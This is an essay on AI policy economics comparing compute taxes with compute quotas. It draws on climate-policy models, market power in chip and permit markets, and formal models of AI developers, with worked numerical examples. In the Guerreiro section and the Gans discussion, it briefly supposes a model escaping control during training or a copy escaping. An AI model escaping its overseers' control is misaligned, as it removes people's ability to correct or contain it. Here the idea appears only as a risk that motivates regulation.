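In Pizer's model, damage depends roughly on warming divided by three degrees, with the result raised to a power. With a power of 2, damage rises gradually, from 1.3% of world output at three degrees of warming to 4.9% at six degrees. With a power of 12, warming below three degrees does almost no damage, and anything above four destroys the economy.

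| | Gradual damage (power of 2) | Catastrophic damage (power of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Best tax per ton of carbon, 2010 to 2060 | $8 rising to $30 | $35 rising to over $500 |
| Best limit in billions of tons, 2010 to 2060 | 13 rising to nearly 34 | 10 falling to under 8 |
| Expected gain over no policy | Tax $138 billion, permits $20 billion | Over $34 trillion from either |
| Better instrument | Tax, by $118 billion | Permits, by over $600 billion |

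Catastrophic damage reverses the ranking only if it rises very steeply with warming. The two instruments were equal at a power of 6, where six degrees of warming destroys nearly half of world output. The results fit Newell and Pizer's finding that quantity limits are better only when it is best to stabilise the accumulated stock quickly. The best policy did not try to stabilise carbon dioxide in the gradual case, but stabilised it by 2100 in the catastrophic case.

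Pizer nevertheless concluded that the argument for quantity limits is shallow. The $600 billion advantage of permits over a tax is less than 2% of the gain from either policy, and the advantage never exceeded 10% in any of his cases. He thinks that features such as enforcement and the use of tax revenue matter in proportion to the total gain, so they could outweigh the choice of instrument. This is a good reason not to delay a strict policy while people argue about its form. It is a weaker reason to be indifferent between the two, because $600 billion is still five times the tax's advantage over permits in the gradual case.

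One of his explanations for the small lead is that permits limit emissions, while the damage depends on temperature. In his model, a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually causes between 1.46 and 4.39 degrees of warming. A limit that is safe in the worst case is therefore stricter than necessary in most others, which is also the main drawback of a tax. Compute has a similar problem, because the danger depends on what models can do, and better algorithms can make models more capable without more chips.

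This kind of imprecision doesn't always help the tax. In the example with a threshold between 9 and 10, suppose each chip-hour is equally likely to count for 20% more or 20% less towards the danger than expected. The regulator then has to cut the quota to 7.5 or raise the tax to $4.50. Both instruments do worse, but the quota's lead grows from $2.25 billion to $5 billion, because the higher tax pushes developers even further below the safe level when demand is low. Imprecision favours the tax only when it leaves the regulator with little idea where the danger begins.

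Two of Pizer's modelling choices also affect the result. He fixed the threshold at three degrees, which favours permits. He argued that if the threshold might lie anywhere from minus three to nine degrees, expected damage would look gradual again and the tax would be better. The argument is sound, but he supported it with a plotted damage curve and left the uncertainty out of his simulations. He also assumed a finite number of possible states, which favours the tax because some tax is always high enough to prevent catastrophe in all of them. Pizer acknowledges that this may not be true in reality.

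He also suggests inferring people's beliefs from the policies they support. In his model, holding emissions steady is best only if there is a well-defined threshold with a catastrophe beyond it. Anyone who argues on economic grounds for freezing compute at a particular level is making a similar claim about where the danger begins.

### Losses with no upper limit

Pizer assumes the regulator knows the probability of every outcome, but for the worst outcomes these probabilities are mostly guesswork. Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that this ignorance can dominate the calculation, a result he called the dismal theorem.

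The argument starts from the fact that people have to use limited data, with few or no extreme cases, to estimate how widely outcomes vary. Because they are unsure of the spread, they should give extreme outcomes more weight than a bell curve would. The probability then falls slowly as outcomes get worse, a pattern called a fat tail. Each remaining dollar also becomes more valuable as society gets poorer. A society left with a hundredth of its income would value another dollar 100 times as much as today on one standard assumption, and 10,000 times as much on another. If the value of a dollar rises fast enough compared with the fall in probability, the expected loss is infinite, and society should give up almost anything now to make the future slightly more secure.

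A simpler version uses only money. Suppose a loss twice as large is always half as likely. Losses between $1 trillion and $2 trillion then add as much to the expected loss as losses between $2 trillion and $4 trillion, or between $4 trillion and $8 trillion, and so on. The expected loss is therefore infinite unless there is a largest possible loss, and each doubling of that maximum adds the same amount again. Weitzman, who did not take the infinite answer literally either, limited how bad the worst outcome could be and found that the result depended heavily on the limit he chose.

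Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that Weitzman's theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the expected loss may be finite, in which case ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works. He also objected that the second condition implies people would pay enormous sums to remove a minute chance of ruin, which they don't. This is a strong objection to the claim that the expected loss is infinite, but it does much less to weaken Weitzman's more modest claim that rare disasters can account for most of the expected harm.

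A fat tail of possible harms is a reason to limit compute more strictly. It might raise the expected harm from $5 per chip-hour to $50, which would justify a much higher tax or a much lower quota. It affects the choice between a tax and a quota only if the tail gets fatter quickly as compute grows, or if the worst cases tend to coincide with high demand. Neither Weitzman's theorem nor Nordhaus's reply establishes whether either condition holds. Taking the theorem literally would not help, because any compute that added to the danger would then do infinite expected harm. If giving up AI also left a small chance of unlimited loss, perhaps from a pandemic that AI could have stopped, both sides of the comparison would be infinite.

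### When the best amount is zero

If the harm is large enough, the best tax and the best quota both amount to a ban. In the example where the threshold may lie anywhere from 0 to 50, raising the cost of the catastrophe from $100 billion to $500 billion raises marginal harm to $10 per chip-hour. That equals the average value of the first unit, so the best quota is zero. A tax of $10 still does $1 billion better than that quota, because developers use 2 units when θ is +2 and none when it is −2. If the catastrophe costs $600 billion or more, marginal harm is at least $12, the most that any chip-hour could be worth. A tax equal to marginal harm then leads to zero use, as a ban does.

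The best amount of compute is therefore certain to be zero only when the first unit does more expected harm than even the most optimistic developer could gain from it. There is then no theoretical economic reason to prefer a tax or a quota, but a ban is simpler in practice because inspectors don't have to count chip-hours. This reasoning can apply to some uses of compute and not others. A government might ban training runs above a certain size because their expected harm exceeds anything developers could gain from them, and still tax smaller ones.

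### When nobody can give probabilities

All these calculations average over possible harms, which requires at least a rough probability for each. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, considers a regulator whose evidence is too weak to provide those probabilities. This regulator lists every probability distribution that fits the evidence, calculates the expected cost of each policy under each distribution, and chooses the policy whose highest expected cost is lowest. If only one distribution fits, this is the same as Weitzman's method. If the evidence gives only a range of possible cost curves and no probabilities, the best permit policy is never worse than the best tax. It is better when the regulator knows nothing specific about how steeply the cost of cutting emissions rises.

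A regulator who sets a quantity can choose the one that minimizes the worst possible total of costs and damage. Under a tax, the quantity depends on a cost curve that nobody knows, so firms may end up far from that point. When both ordinary risk and severe uncertainty are present, Hill finds that taxes do better if ordinary risk dominates and permits do better if the severe uncertainty is greater.

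Hill's result gives some support to the view that deep uncertainty favours caps, but for a different reason from the usual one. It depends on uncertainty about what it costs firms to cut back, and would hold even if the damage were well understood. The equivalent for compute is uncertainty about how quickly extra chip-hours lose value to developers. Hill judges from the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that the slope of carbon-cutting costs is already uncertain enough to make permits better than taxes. A regulator setting the first tax on frontier compute would probably know even less about developers.

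The worst-case rule is open to dispute, however, because it gives a far-fetched cost curve as much weight as a likely one once the regulator has listed both. The result therefore depends heavily on which curves the regulator leaves out. Hill cites several researchers in economics, philosophy and climate science who defend such rules for policy under severe uncertainty. A regulator who prefers to use rough probabilities would return to Weitzman's comparison of slopes.

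### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

A regulator may also be able to learn more before allowing a dangerous step. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that this chance to learn makes waiting valuable when the step cannot be undone. Suppose a very large training run would produce a model worth $10 billion a year for two years, with a 10% chance that the model causes a permanent loss of $150 billion. Going ahead now has an expected value of $5 billion, which is $20 billion in benefits minus $15 billion in expected harm. If a year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, waiting has an expected value of $9 billion, because it gives up the first year's $10 billion but leaves a 90% chance of safely gaining $10 billion in the second. The extra $4 billion is a reason to be stricter now, under a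 tax or a quota.

Waiting only has this value if people learn something in the meantime. If nobody can discover the danger without building the model, the regulator will face the same gamble next year with only $10 billion to gain, having lost $5 billion by waiting. felipecalerof makes a related argument against pausing too early, which is that preparation is most useful when models are close to the dangerous level, and a pause far below it keeps researchers from finding out where that level is. Chips and algorithms also keep improving during a pause, which creates an overhang, or unused capacity. Developers can use this capacity all at once when the pause ends, and one large jump gives less warning of a threshold than several small steps.

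In the climate models, expected learning has only a small effect on whether a tax or a quota is better. Karp and Traeger cite a 2006 study by Karp and Jiangfeng Zhang, which found that expected learning slightly favours taxes, as does frequent revision of the rule. These findings concern harms that stricter policy can partly offset later. A higher tax next year would not reverse a permanent loss of human control caused by a tax that was too low, so frequent revision does little to remove the quota's advantage near a known threshold.

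Experience can also make an unknown threshold partly known. Suppose the regulator first thought the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 50 units, and developers have since used 8 units without a catastrophe. If the danger depends only on the amount of compute and would have appeared immediately, the first 8 units are safe. Each chip-hour beyond them causes about $2.40 of expected harm. The best quota is now about 9.6 units, and it outperforms the best tax by $0.7 billion, whereas the tax was previously ahead by $1 billion.

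This argument for a cap a little above current use is weaker for AI than for a stable technology. A dangerous model might do nothing harmful for months, and better algorithms may make the same 8 units more dangerous next year. Growing demand also weakens the argument. If the first unit rose in average value from $10 to $15, developers would use well over 8 units under the best tax even when θ was −2. Each extra chip-hour would then add the same risk across the whole range they might choose, and the tax would again outperform the cap, by about $1.4 billion.

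## How a concentrated market changes the comparison

A few companies sell the most advanced chips, and a few cloud companies and developers buy most of them. Companies this large can move prices, so a tax may change their behaviour by much more or much less than Weitzman's model predicts. The comparisons so far left this out by treating developers as able to buy as much compute as they like at a steady price.

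### Sellers who already hold back

A seller with market power produces less than competing sellers would, because to sell more it must lower the price of every unit. Suppose developers will pay 100 − Q dollars per unit when Q units of compute are for sale, and each unit costs $20 to produce. Competing sellers expand production to 80 units, where the price falls to $20. A single seller stops at 40 units and charges $60, because each additional unit would add less than $20 to its revenue.

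If compute is harmful, this restriction already achieves part of the reduction that a tax would aim for. The economist James Buchanan argued in 1969 that governments should charge polluters for the full harm only in "situations of competition", according to Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*. *The Pigouvian tax rule under monopoly* (Barnett, 1980) derives the best tax for a monopolist, which is below the marginal harm. In the example, the best tax equals the marginal harm minus one dollar for each unit in the best quantity.

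| Harm per unit | Best quantity | Best tax if sellers compete | Best tax on a single seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 40 | $40 | None |
| $50 | 30 | $50 | $20 |
| $60 | 20 | $60 | $40 |
| $70 | 10 | $70 | $60 |
| $80 | 0 | $80 | $80 |

The gap between the two taxes closes as the harm grows, so Buchanan's objection, which is strong when the harm is moderate, becomes weak when the harm is so large that little compute is worth using.

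The best quota is the same whether or not the sellers compete, so a regulator can set it without knowing how much market power they have. A mistake about market power matters much more under a tax. If the harm is $50 per unit and the regulator charges the full $50, a single seller cuts back to 15 units, half the best amount, and society ends up worse off than with no tax. *Effluent taxation in monopoly markets* explains that whether a full tax on a monopolist helps depends on how large the harm is compared with the seller's profit margin. Here the margin is $40, and the full tax helps only if the harm is more than about $53.

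The best evidence on the size of this effect comes from *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, 2016), which models the American cement industry. When a ton of carbon does $45 of harm, the model's best tax is only $15 for inland plants, which face little foreign competition, and $5 for coastal plants, where imports would replace much of the lost production. If the harm were $30 a ton, taxing it in full would leave society $18 billion worse off, partly because some plants would close and the survivors would have even more market power. These results suggest that for moderate harm in a concentrated industry, the gains from a full tax are not much larger than such losses, contrary to what other economists had expected.

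### When developers race

Buchanan's argument assumes that compute is worth as much to society as to the developer who buys it. This is doubtful when developers are racing for leadership, because part of what a developer earns from a stronger model is business taken from a rival, which benefits the developer but not society.

If the race between developers accounts for $15 of what they will pay for each unit of compute, the best tax with competing sellers is $15 above the marginal harm. With a single seller and a harm of $50, the race raises the best tax from $20 to $50. The tax then equals the harm, because the effects of the race and the seller's market power happen to cancel out. The true figure for AI could be higher or lower than $15. The race may give customers better and cheaper models, but developers may cut corners on safety to stay ahead, which increases the harm from each unit.

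Economists have found similar exceptions for pollution. Katsoulacos and Xepapadeas, in *Environmental Policy Under Oligopoly with Endogenous Market Structure*, show that the best tax can exceed the marginal harm when firms are free to enter the market. One possible reason is that too many firms enter and duplicate each other's fixed costs, much as several AI developers may each spend billions of dollars training similar models. They also find that a licence fee combined with a tax below the marginal harm can do better than a tax alone.

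### Taxing chips that are already scarce

Chip factories take years to build, so supply may be nearly fixed in the short run. If demand and cost stay the same but sellers have capacity for only 30 units, developers bid the price up to $70, which is $50 above the cost of production. This $50 is a scarcity rent, the part of the price that exists because supply is limited.

If the sellers compete, a tax of up to $50 per unit takes this rent from them without reducing compute use. At $40, for example, they receive $30 per unit after tax, which still covers their cost, so they keep selling all 30 units. Developers still pay $70, because that is what the 30th unit is worth to them, and the government collects $1,200.

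A single seller starts to cut back once the tax passes $20. The 30th unit costs $20 to make and adds only about $40 to the seller's revenue, because selling it means lowering the price of the others.

| Rule | Units used if sellers compete | Units used with a single seller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Tax of $20 | 30 | 30 |
| Tax of $40 | 30 | 20 |
| Tax of $50 | 30 | 15 |
| Tax of $60 | 20 | 10 |
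| Quota of 20 | 20 | 20 |

Any quota below 30 units reduces use at once in both cases. To cut use to 20 units with a tax, a regulator has to know how large the rent is and whether the sellers compete. If developers become willing to pay $20 more per unit, competing sellers facing a $60 tax will again sell all 30 units.

Taxes have this weakness mainly in the short run, because the rent also gives sellers a reason to build new factories. If an extra unit of capacity costs $30 on top of the $20, sellers will expand as long as their rent is above $30. A tax of $25 leaves them with $25, so they stop expanding. The tax would not reduce this year's compute, but it would prevent growth in later years. That might be enough if only systems much larger than today's are dangerous.

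The tax also has to reach every buyer. If two equally large countries share the 30 units and only one charges a $20 tax, sellers will ship more chips to the other until they earn the same in both. Use falls from 15 units to 10 in the taxing country and rises from 15 to 20 in the other, so the world total stays at 30. A national quota of 10 units would have the same effect.

### From the chip maker to the developer

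A tax on chips affects developers only through the prices chip makers and cloud companies charge. Pass-through is the share of a tax that shows up in the buyer's price. In the example, competing sellers with spare capacity pass on the whole tax, a single seller with spare capacity passes on half, and competing sellers short of capacity pass on nothing until the tax exceeds their rent.

Pass-through is lower still when companies at several stages add their own mark-ups. If one chip maker with spare capacity sells to one cloud company, the chip maker charges $60 and the cloud company adds $20. Developers pay $80 and use 20 units, half of what they would use if a single company owned both businesses. An $8 tax raises the price to developers by only $2, but it still cuts use by 10%, from 20 units to 18. That is the same percentage as in a competitive market with spare capacity, where use falls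 from 80 to 72.

In this simple chain, it makes no difference which company is taxed. If the chip maker pays the $8 tax, it raises its price to $64 and keeps $56. If the cloud company pays the tax, it is willing to pay only $56 for the chip. But real contracts can fix chip prices for years, and until those contracts expire, the taxed company may bear the tax itself. Faivre and Cen therefore advise governments to ask who will bear the burden before deciding whom to tax.

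A quota also creates a rent, and who gets it depends partly on how the government distributes the permits. Suppose the government issues permits for 20 units when competing sellers have capacity for 30. The sellers have chips to spare, so the price of compute falls to $20. Developers value the 20th unit at $80, so a permit is worth $60. If the government auctions the permits, it collects $1,200, the same amount a tax of $60 per unit would raise. Fullerton (2001) sets out the conditions under which a corrective tax and a government sale of permits are equivalent. If the government instead gives the permits to established developers in proportion to their past use, those developers receive the $1,200 and newcomers have to buy permits from them.

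A dominant chip maker could take this rent. Developers can use only 20 units and value each at $80 or more, so the chip maker charges $80 per unit. Permits are then worth nothing, an auction raises no money, and the chip maker keeps the whole $1,200. A tax of $40 per unit would also reduce its sales to 20 units, but the government would receive $800. The government could collect the same amount from an auction by refusing to sell permits for less than $40.

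Free permits can also affect which companies survive. In the cement model, they slowed plant closures, and permits given out in proportion to current production did even better because they rewarded firms for producing more. Allocating compute permits this way would defeat the purpose of a cap, since developers would earn permits by using more compute.

### Cornering the permit market

Permit trading gives large companies another way to use their power. Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, modelled a market in which one firm is large enough to move the price of permits. Montero (2009) explains in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* that if this firm has more permits than it needs, it sells too few, because each sale lowers the price. If it has fewer than it needs, it keeps the price down by buying too few.

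Suppose compute is capped at 12 units, and one large developer and a group of small ones each value their next unit at 20 − q dollars, where q is the number of units they already use. The best division is 6 units each, with permits at $14. If the large developer receives all 12 permits, it sells only 4, which raises the price to $16. If it receives none, it buys only 4, which lowers the price to $12. It has a reason to distort the market unless it receives exactly 6 permits and doesn't need to trade. Montero notes that regulators rarely know enough to allocate permits this precisely.

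Total compute is 12 units in all three cases, so the cap still limits the danger. The poor division of permits lowers the value of developers' compute by only about 2%.

The damage is greater if a large developer buys permits to keep out a competitor. If a newcomer could earn $60 with four permits, but its entry would cost the large developer $100 in profit, the large developer will outbid the newcomer even if it has no use for the permits. Leaving them unused keeps compute below the cap, which may reduce the danger for now, but customers lose the benefit of a new competitor.

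Regulators may find it hard to detect such behaviour. Montero describes a large firm that dominates both the permit market and the market for its product. Both prices are above the competitive level, yet the firm neither buys nor sells permits, just as it would under perfect competition. He also cites Kolstad and Wolak, who argue that electricity companies in California used the market for nitrogen-oxide permits to increase their power over electricity prices. Plants selling into that electricity market had received nearly a quarter of the permits.

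The danger from permits that companies can save for later years depends on who receives them. Montero describes a simulation with one large firm and a group of small firms that together match its size. When the large firm starts with all the stored permits, it sells them slowly, which raises the opening price by 55% and total costs by 28%. When it starts with none, it lowers the opening price by less than 5%, because the sellers know it will need more permits later and hold out for a better price. A generous free allocation to the leading developer would therefore be riskier than making it buy its permits.

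These models may still be a poor guide to frontier AI, where there may be few small developers to trade with. Montero considers the theory weak for markets where every trader is large. A regulator could limit how many permits one company may hold, or make permits expire quickly. A tax avoids the problem altogether, because a newcomer can always use more compute by paying the same rate as everyone else.

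### Firms that own the whole chain

Some companies design chips, run a cloud and train their own models. When a chip maker and a cloud company merge, one of the two mark-ups disappears. In the earlier chain, a merger would cut the price to developers from $80 to $60 and double their use from 20 units to 40. Customers would benefit, but a regulator worried about catastrophe would need a higher tax to keep use at 20.

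A charge on rented compute would also give these integrated companies an advantage unless it covered their internal use. If a chip-hour rents for $3 and the government adds $1, independent developers pay a third more. That could drive some of them out and leave the market more concentrated.

Under a quota, competition depends partly on who holds the permits. If data-centre operators hold them, an operator that also develops models could keep its permitted compute for those models and refuse to rent any to rivals. It would lose the rent they would have paid, so it would do this only if weakening them was worth more. If developers hold the permits, a rival still needs someone to sell it chips or computing time. Concentration does help regulators, because they have fewer companies to inspect.

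Both taxes and quotas can also discourage new developers because complying with them has fixed costs. If meters, audits and lawyers cost $20 million a year, a developer that uses a billion chip-hours a year pays 2 cents per chip-hour, and one that uses 10 million pays $2. Faivre and Cen argue that taxes are easier on small firms than most AI rules, because companies already have accountants and file tax returns. This advantage is smaller for a compute tax, which may require a new system for counting chip-hours. The government could exempt developers below a certain size, but they would then have a reason to stay just below it.

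Making entry harder is not necessarily a mistake. The licence fee that Katsoulacos and Xepapadeas recommend is itself a fixed cost, and fewer developers might mean less racing. But a compliance cost falls on careful and reckless newcomers alike.

### Weitzman's comparison with market power

Market power also affects Weitzman's slope rule. *Weitzman revisited* (Heuson 2008; journal version 2010) compares a tax with a fixed emission limit when a few identical firms sell the same product. The firms can cut pollution by producing less or by installing equipment such as filters, and the regulator is unsure what the equipment costs.

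Each firm chooses the mix of producing less and installing equipment that is cheapest for itself. When it produces less, the price of its product rises, so its customers bear part of the cost. The firm therefore cuts production too much and installs too little equipment under both the tax and the limit. This waste shrinks as the required cuts get deeper, because the gap narrows between what the last unit is worth to customers and what it adds to the firm's revenue.

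Heuson finds that the industry's marginal cost of cutting pollution rises faster in a concentrated market than under competition. By Weitzman's rule, this favours the tax, because marginal harm now has to rise faster for the limit to do better. A regulator who ignores market power may choose a limit when a tax would be better but will never make the opposite mistake. The range in which the regulator can make this mistake widens as the number of firms falls.

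This range is narrow, however. Heuson's formulas imply that market power raises the slope of marginal harm needed for the limit to outperform the tax. The increase is less than one-eighth with one firm and less than about 4% with two. In the earlier example of fast-rising harm, d was four times b, so an increase this small would not change the result. Uncertainty about where the danger begins, or about the size of the scarcity rent, could easily matter more.

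For compute, the equivalent of a filter is an algorithm that gives customers the same service with fewer chip-hours. A developer with market power would raise its prices and serve fewer customers instead of spending more on efficiency, as it should. The model suits this commercial use of compute better than it suits research, which a developer does not sell directly to customers. It also leaves out the race for leadership, and all its firms are identical.

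Heuson left out tradable permits because large firms might manipulate the permit market. Mansur (2013), in *Prices versus quantities*, finds that permits may still do better than a tax when competition is weak. Unlike a tax rate, the price of a permit can change. A large firm that holds back production may free some permits and so lower their price for every firm, including itself. Under some conditions, this leads large firms to produce more. For compute, the extra production is a benefit only if the cap is low enough to be safe when developers use all of it.

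## Formal models of AI developers under taxes and limits

Economists have also modeled AI developers specifically. Unlike the general comparison of taxes and quotas, these models account for developers learning about the danger as they work, often before the regulator does, and deciding how much of their compute to use for safety.

### A tax equal to the expected harm

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models one developer that sells an AI system to identical households over two periods. The developer chooses how far the system goes beyond the current state of the art. A more advanced system is more useful, but its side effects are harder to predict, and the expected harm grows at an increasing rate. In the first period, the developer can release the system to everyone or test it on a few households. In the second, it can go ahead with the system or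 withdraw it. The regulator sees how advanced the system is and how the tests turn out, but not what the developer believes. The developer is a monopolist, but it charges each household exactly what the system is worth to that household, so it has no reason to restrict sales and its market power doesn't complicate the tax.

The developer suffers as much from the side effects as any one household does, but ignores the harm to everyone else. Both the developer and society favour immediate release when uncertainty about harm is low, and testing first when it is very high. At intermediate levels of uncertainty, the developer releases a system that society would be better off testing first. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore argue that banning the riskiest systems would not be enough.

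The efficient tax makes the developer pay for the harm to all households. A government could collect it after the harm has happened or charge the expected amount in advance. Suppose a release would earn the developer $10 billion and has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of damage, for an expected harm of $50 billion. Either tax would stop the release if the developer could pay any bill. But in the model a developer never pays more than its revenue, so Shavell's judgment-proof problem returns. A tax collected afterwards would cost the developer only $0.1 billion on average, so it would go ahead. A charge in advance would still stop the release, because the charge would take the whole $10 billion and leave the developer nothing to gain.

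A compute tax shares this advantage because it is also due before any harm occurs. But it is much cruder than Guerreiro and colleagues' tax, which depends on the expected harm of a particular system. A compute tax is the same for a dangerous training run as for a harmless one of equal size.

A tax on actual harm also deters a developer less if it thinks catastrophe is less likely than the regulator does. A developer that puts the chance at 0.01% instead of 1% expects the tax to cost $0.5 billion, even if it would have to pay in full, and releases the system. The regulator could correct for this by charging optimistic developers more, but it cannot observe their beliefs, and every developer would overstate its worry to get the lower rate.

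Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that corrective taxes are unworkable for AI, but their own model suggests that a charge set in advance from the regulator's estimate is less vulnerable to disagreement than that conclusion implies. The developer owes the same amount whatever it believes, so its optimism affects the release decision only through its own tiny share of the harm. Optimism has more effect on what the developer builds, because an optimist expects the tests to find no problems and the later tax to be low, and so invests in a riskier system than society would choose. The regulator could also be wrong. If the true chance of harm is 0.01%, the advance charge blocks a release with a net value of $9.5 billion.

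They then consider two rules that don't involve a tax. A regulator could announce that it will approve only systems at the ideal level of innovation. This would be efficient if developers believed it, but the regulator would also want to approve a different system if one had already been built and turned out to be beneficial. Under the more realistic rule, which resembles the approval of medicines, the regulator decides case by case whether to require a test and whether to allow a release. The regulator then makes the best decision about any given system, but developers still tend to build systems that are too risky, because they collect the revenue and bear little of the harm that remains after approval.

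Testing can also justify more innovation. In one numerical example, an unregulated developer chooses an innovation level of 0.6 and releases the system at once. A society that had to release without a test would choose 0.16, but one that could test first would choose 10.7. A limit that is right when nobody can test would therefore be far too strict when tests work well. This conclusion assumes that building the system is harmless, that a test on a handful of households is both safe and informative, and that withdrawing the system ends the harm. These assumptions suit some commercial products but fail for a model that escapes control during training, before anyone has asked for approval. A limit on compute could prevent such an escape, but an approval rule could not.

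### When dearer compute makes AI less safe

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the developer can test its system but cannot spend compute on making it safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models two or more developers that can, and that race for a prize. Each buys compute and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that harms everyone. The regulator knows what each developer is capable of and can influence the price of compute, but it cannot dictate how developers divide it.

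If a developer spends X_p units of compute on performance and X_s on safety, its performance and safety are

p = B·X_p^β and s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ).

Here s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B are constants, α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Multiplying both kinds of compute by c multiplies s by c^(α − θβ). Using less compute therefore makes a developer safer only if θβ is larger than α. Jensen and colleagues find the same condition when identical developers choose their own spending: a higher price of compute improves safety if and only if

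θ > α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster start at 9 to 1, and a tax halves both kinds of spending. If θ is 1.5, the odds rise to 10.7 and the chance that this developer causes a disaster falls from 10% to 8.5%. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall to 7.6 and the chance rises to 11.7%. In the full model, developers also change how they divide their compute, so Jensen and colleagues solve it numerically. The condition still holds, whether every developer can cause a disaster or only the winner can.

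A quota on total compute has the same weakness. Under either instrument, a developer shifts compute between performance and safety until an extra unit is worth the same in both uses. If identical developers use the same total compute under a tax as under a quota, they also divide it the same way and create the same risk. The result is a reason for governments to treat safety work differently from other work, whichever instrument they choose. A charge or limit on performance compute alone would avoid the problem whenever θ is positive, but the same chips can be used for both purposes, and developers would have a strong incentive to label their research as safety.

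Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues cite many experiments in which performance follows a formula like theirs, but far fewer in which safety does. If safety gains less from extra compute than performance does, a tax is more likely to help. With α at 0.25 and β still at 0.5, θ has to exceed only 0.5, rather than 1, for a tax to help.

The model also lets the regulator charge developers different prices. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster as unlikely as the regulator wants, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may do the opposite if the rivals cut corners to keep up. When safety becomes much harder as performance improves, helping the leader is usually better than helping a follower, since a closer race puts more pressure on everyone. Tax exemptions or free permits for small developers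 could therefore increase the danger by making the race closer. However, the model does not allow developers to enter or leave the race, so it does not cover what happens when a tax drives the followers out.

In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen writes that changing compute prices alone does not look especially promising and that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit is probably much better. A permit scheme could do the same by reserving some permits for developers who pass. Either scheme needs an audit that developers cannot pass by using compute just to look safe.

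### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Prices and limits may also have to change as people learn how dangerous AI is. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model this in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). As Guerreiro and colleagues describe the model, a new technology might cause a disaster, and society gradually learns whether it will, even if no one adopts it. This is a reason to delay adoption, as in Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting. Joshua Gans replied that people may learn about the harms only by using the technology, in which case faster adoption can be better, especially if people can reverse it.

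In an invented example of a rule that changes over time, full use of a new AI service is worth $10 billion a year, but there is a 20% chance that it does $70 billion of harm a year. The expected harm is $14 billion, so full use loses $4 billion a year on average. If researchers will find out within a year whether the service is harmful, whether or not anyone uses it, the best quota for the first year is zero. The regulator then lifts the quota if the service is safe, which gives an expected gain of $8 billion in each later year.

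If only use can reveal the harm, a quota of zero prevents anyone from finding out whether it exists, and the $8 billion a year is never gained. Suppose a trial with 5% of customers would settle the question. The trial loses $0.2 billion on average in the first year, which is small compared with the value of the information. The quota should therefore start at 5%, then rise to 100% or fall to zero depending on the result.

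A tax equal to the trial's expected harm would cost the developer $0.7 billion, but the trial would earn it only $0.5 billion. The developer would still go ahead if it expected the tax to disappear after a good result and could keep the later profits. It would not go ahead if the law fixed the tax for years. It also might not if competitors could use the result to launch similar services, since each developer would then prefer to let another go first. A government relying on a tax would have to set the early rate below the expected harm, or promise in advance to lower it when the evidence is reassuring.

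Gans's argument is stronger for customer use than for frontier training, because a regulator can end a trial of a customer service but nobody can undo a dangerous discovery. Even a small trial might carry the full danger if a single copy of the model could escape or be stolen. For these harms, Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay is more convincing, but only if outside research can reveal the danger without anyone building the model.

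### Limits when the developer knows more

In both of those models, the regulator learns as much as everyone else. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, assume instead that the developer learns privately as it develops the technology. The regulator sees how far development has gone, but does not know what the developer has discovered, how fast it learns, or whether it can learn anything. The regulator can choose any schedule of payments, including flat taxes, rising taxes and hard limits. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the schedule that maximizes the regulator's expected benefit in the worst case, across all the ways the developer might learn.

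In this model, the best policy is a hard limit on development, with a fixed fee for taking part but no tax on extra development below the limit. This result depends on the assumption that the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would with the same information. If the developer becomes so pessimistic that it stops early, the regulator would therefore want it to stop too. A tax on each unit could make this signal unreliable by causing the developer to stop when continuing would be good for society. Above the limit, the danger is "weak optimism", when the developer is just confident enough to continue but society would not take the risk.

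Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, each unit of development is worth $1 billion to the developer and to society. If it is dangerous, the developer loses $1 billion per unit, and society loses that plus 0.1 × l² billion dollars, where l is the number of units. The table compares four rules when the developer can reach at most 1,000 units, and it excludes tax revenue. In the right-hand column, early tests either prove the technology dangerous or leave the developer 90% sure that it is safe.

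| Rule | Society's expected gain if the developer learns nothing ($ billion) | Society's expected gain if it runs the tests ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −19,400 | −8,178 |
| Flat tax of $0.8 billion per unit | 0 | −8,178 |
| Tax rate that rises steadily to $1 billion at 15 units | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| Limit of 15 units | 4.5 | 8.7 |

The flat tax stops a developer that is 80% sure of safety. One that is 90% sure breaks even on each unit and, if it chooses to continue, goes to the maximum of 1,000 units. Without that maximum, every flat tax below $1 billion would expose society to unlimited losses, and any higher tax would stop all development. The limit guarantees an expected gain of at least $4.5 billion whatever the developer learns.

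The rising tax also prevents runaway development, and Koh and Sanguanmoo confirm that a sufficiently steep one does so in general. If each extra unit of the dangerous technology did the same amount of harm, however, a flat tax could give the developer the same reasons to stop as society has, and would do as well as a limit.

The 2024 model counts the fee as a benefit to the regulator, which fits poorly with the aim of preventing catastrophe. On that assumption, the best rule in the example is a limit of 30 units and a fee of $18 billion, even though society's expected gain from the technology itself is zero at that limit. A government that cares only about the technology's effects would keep the limit at 15 units.

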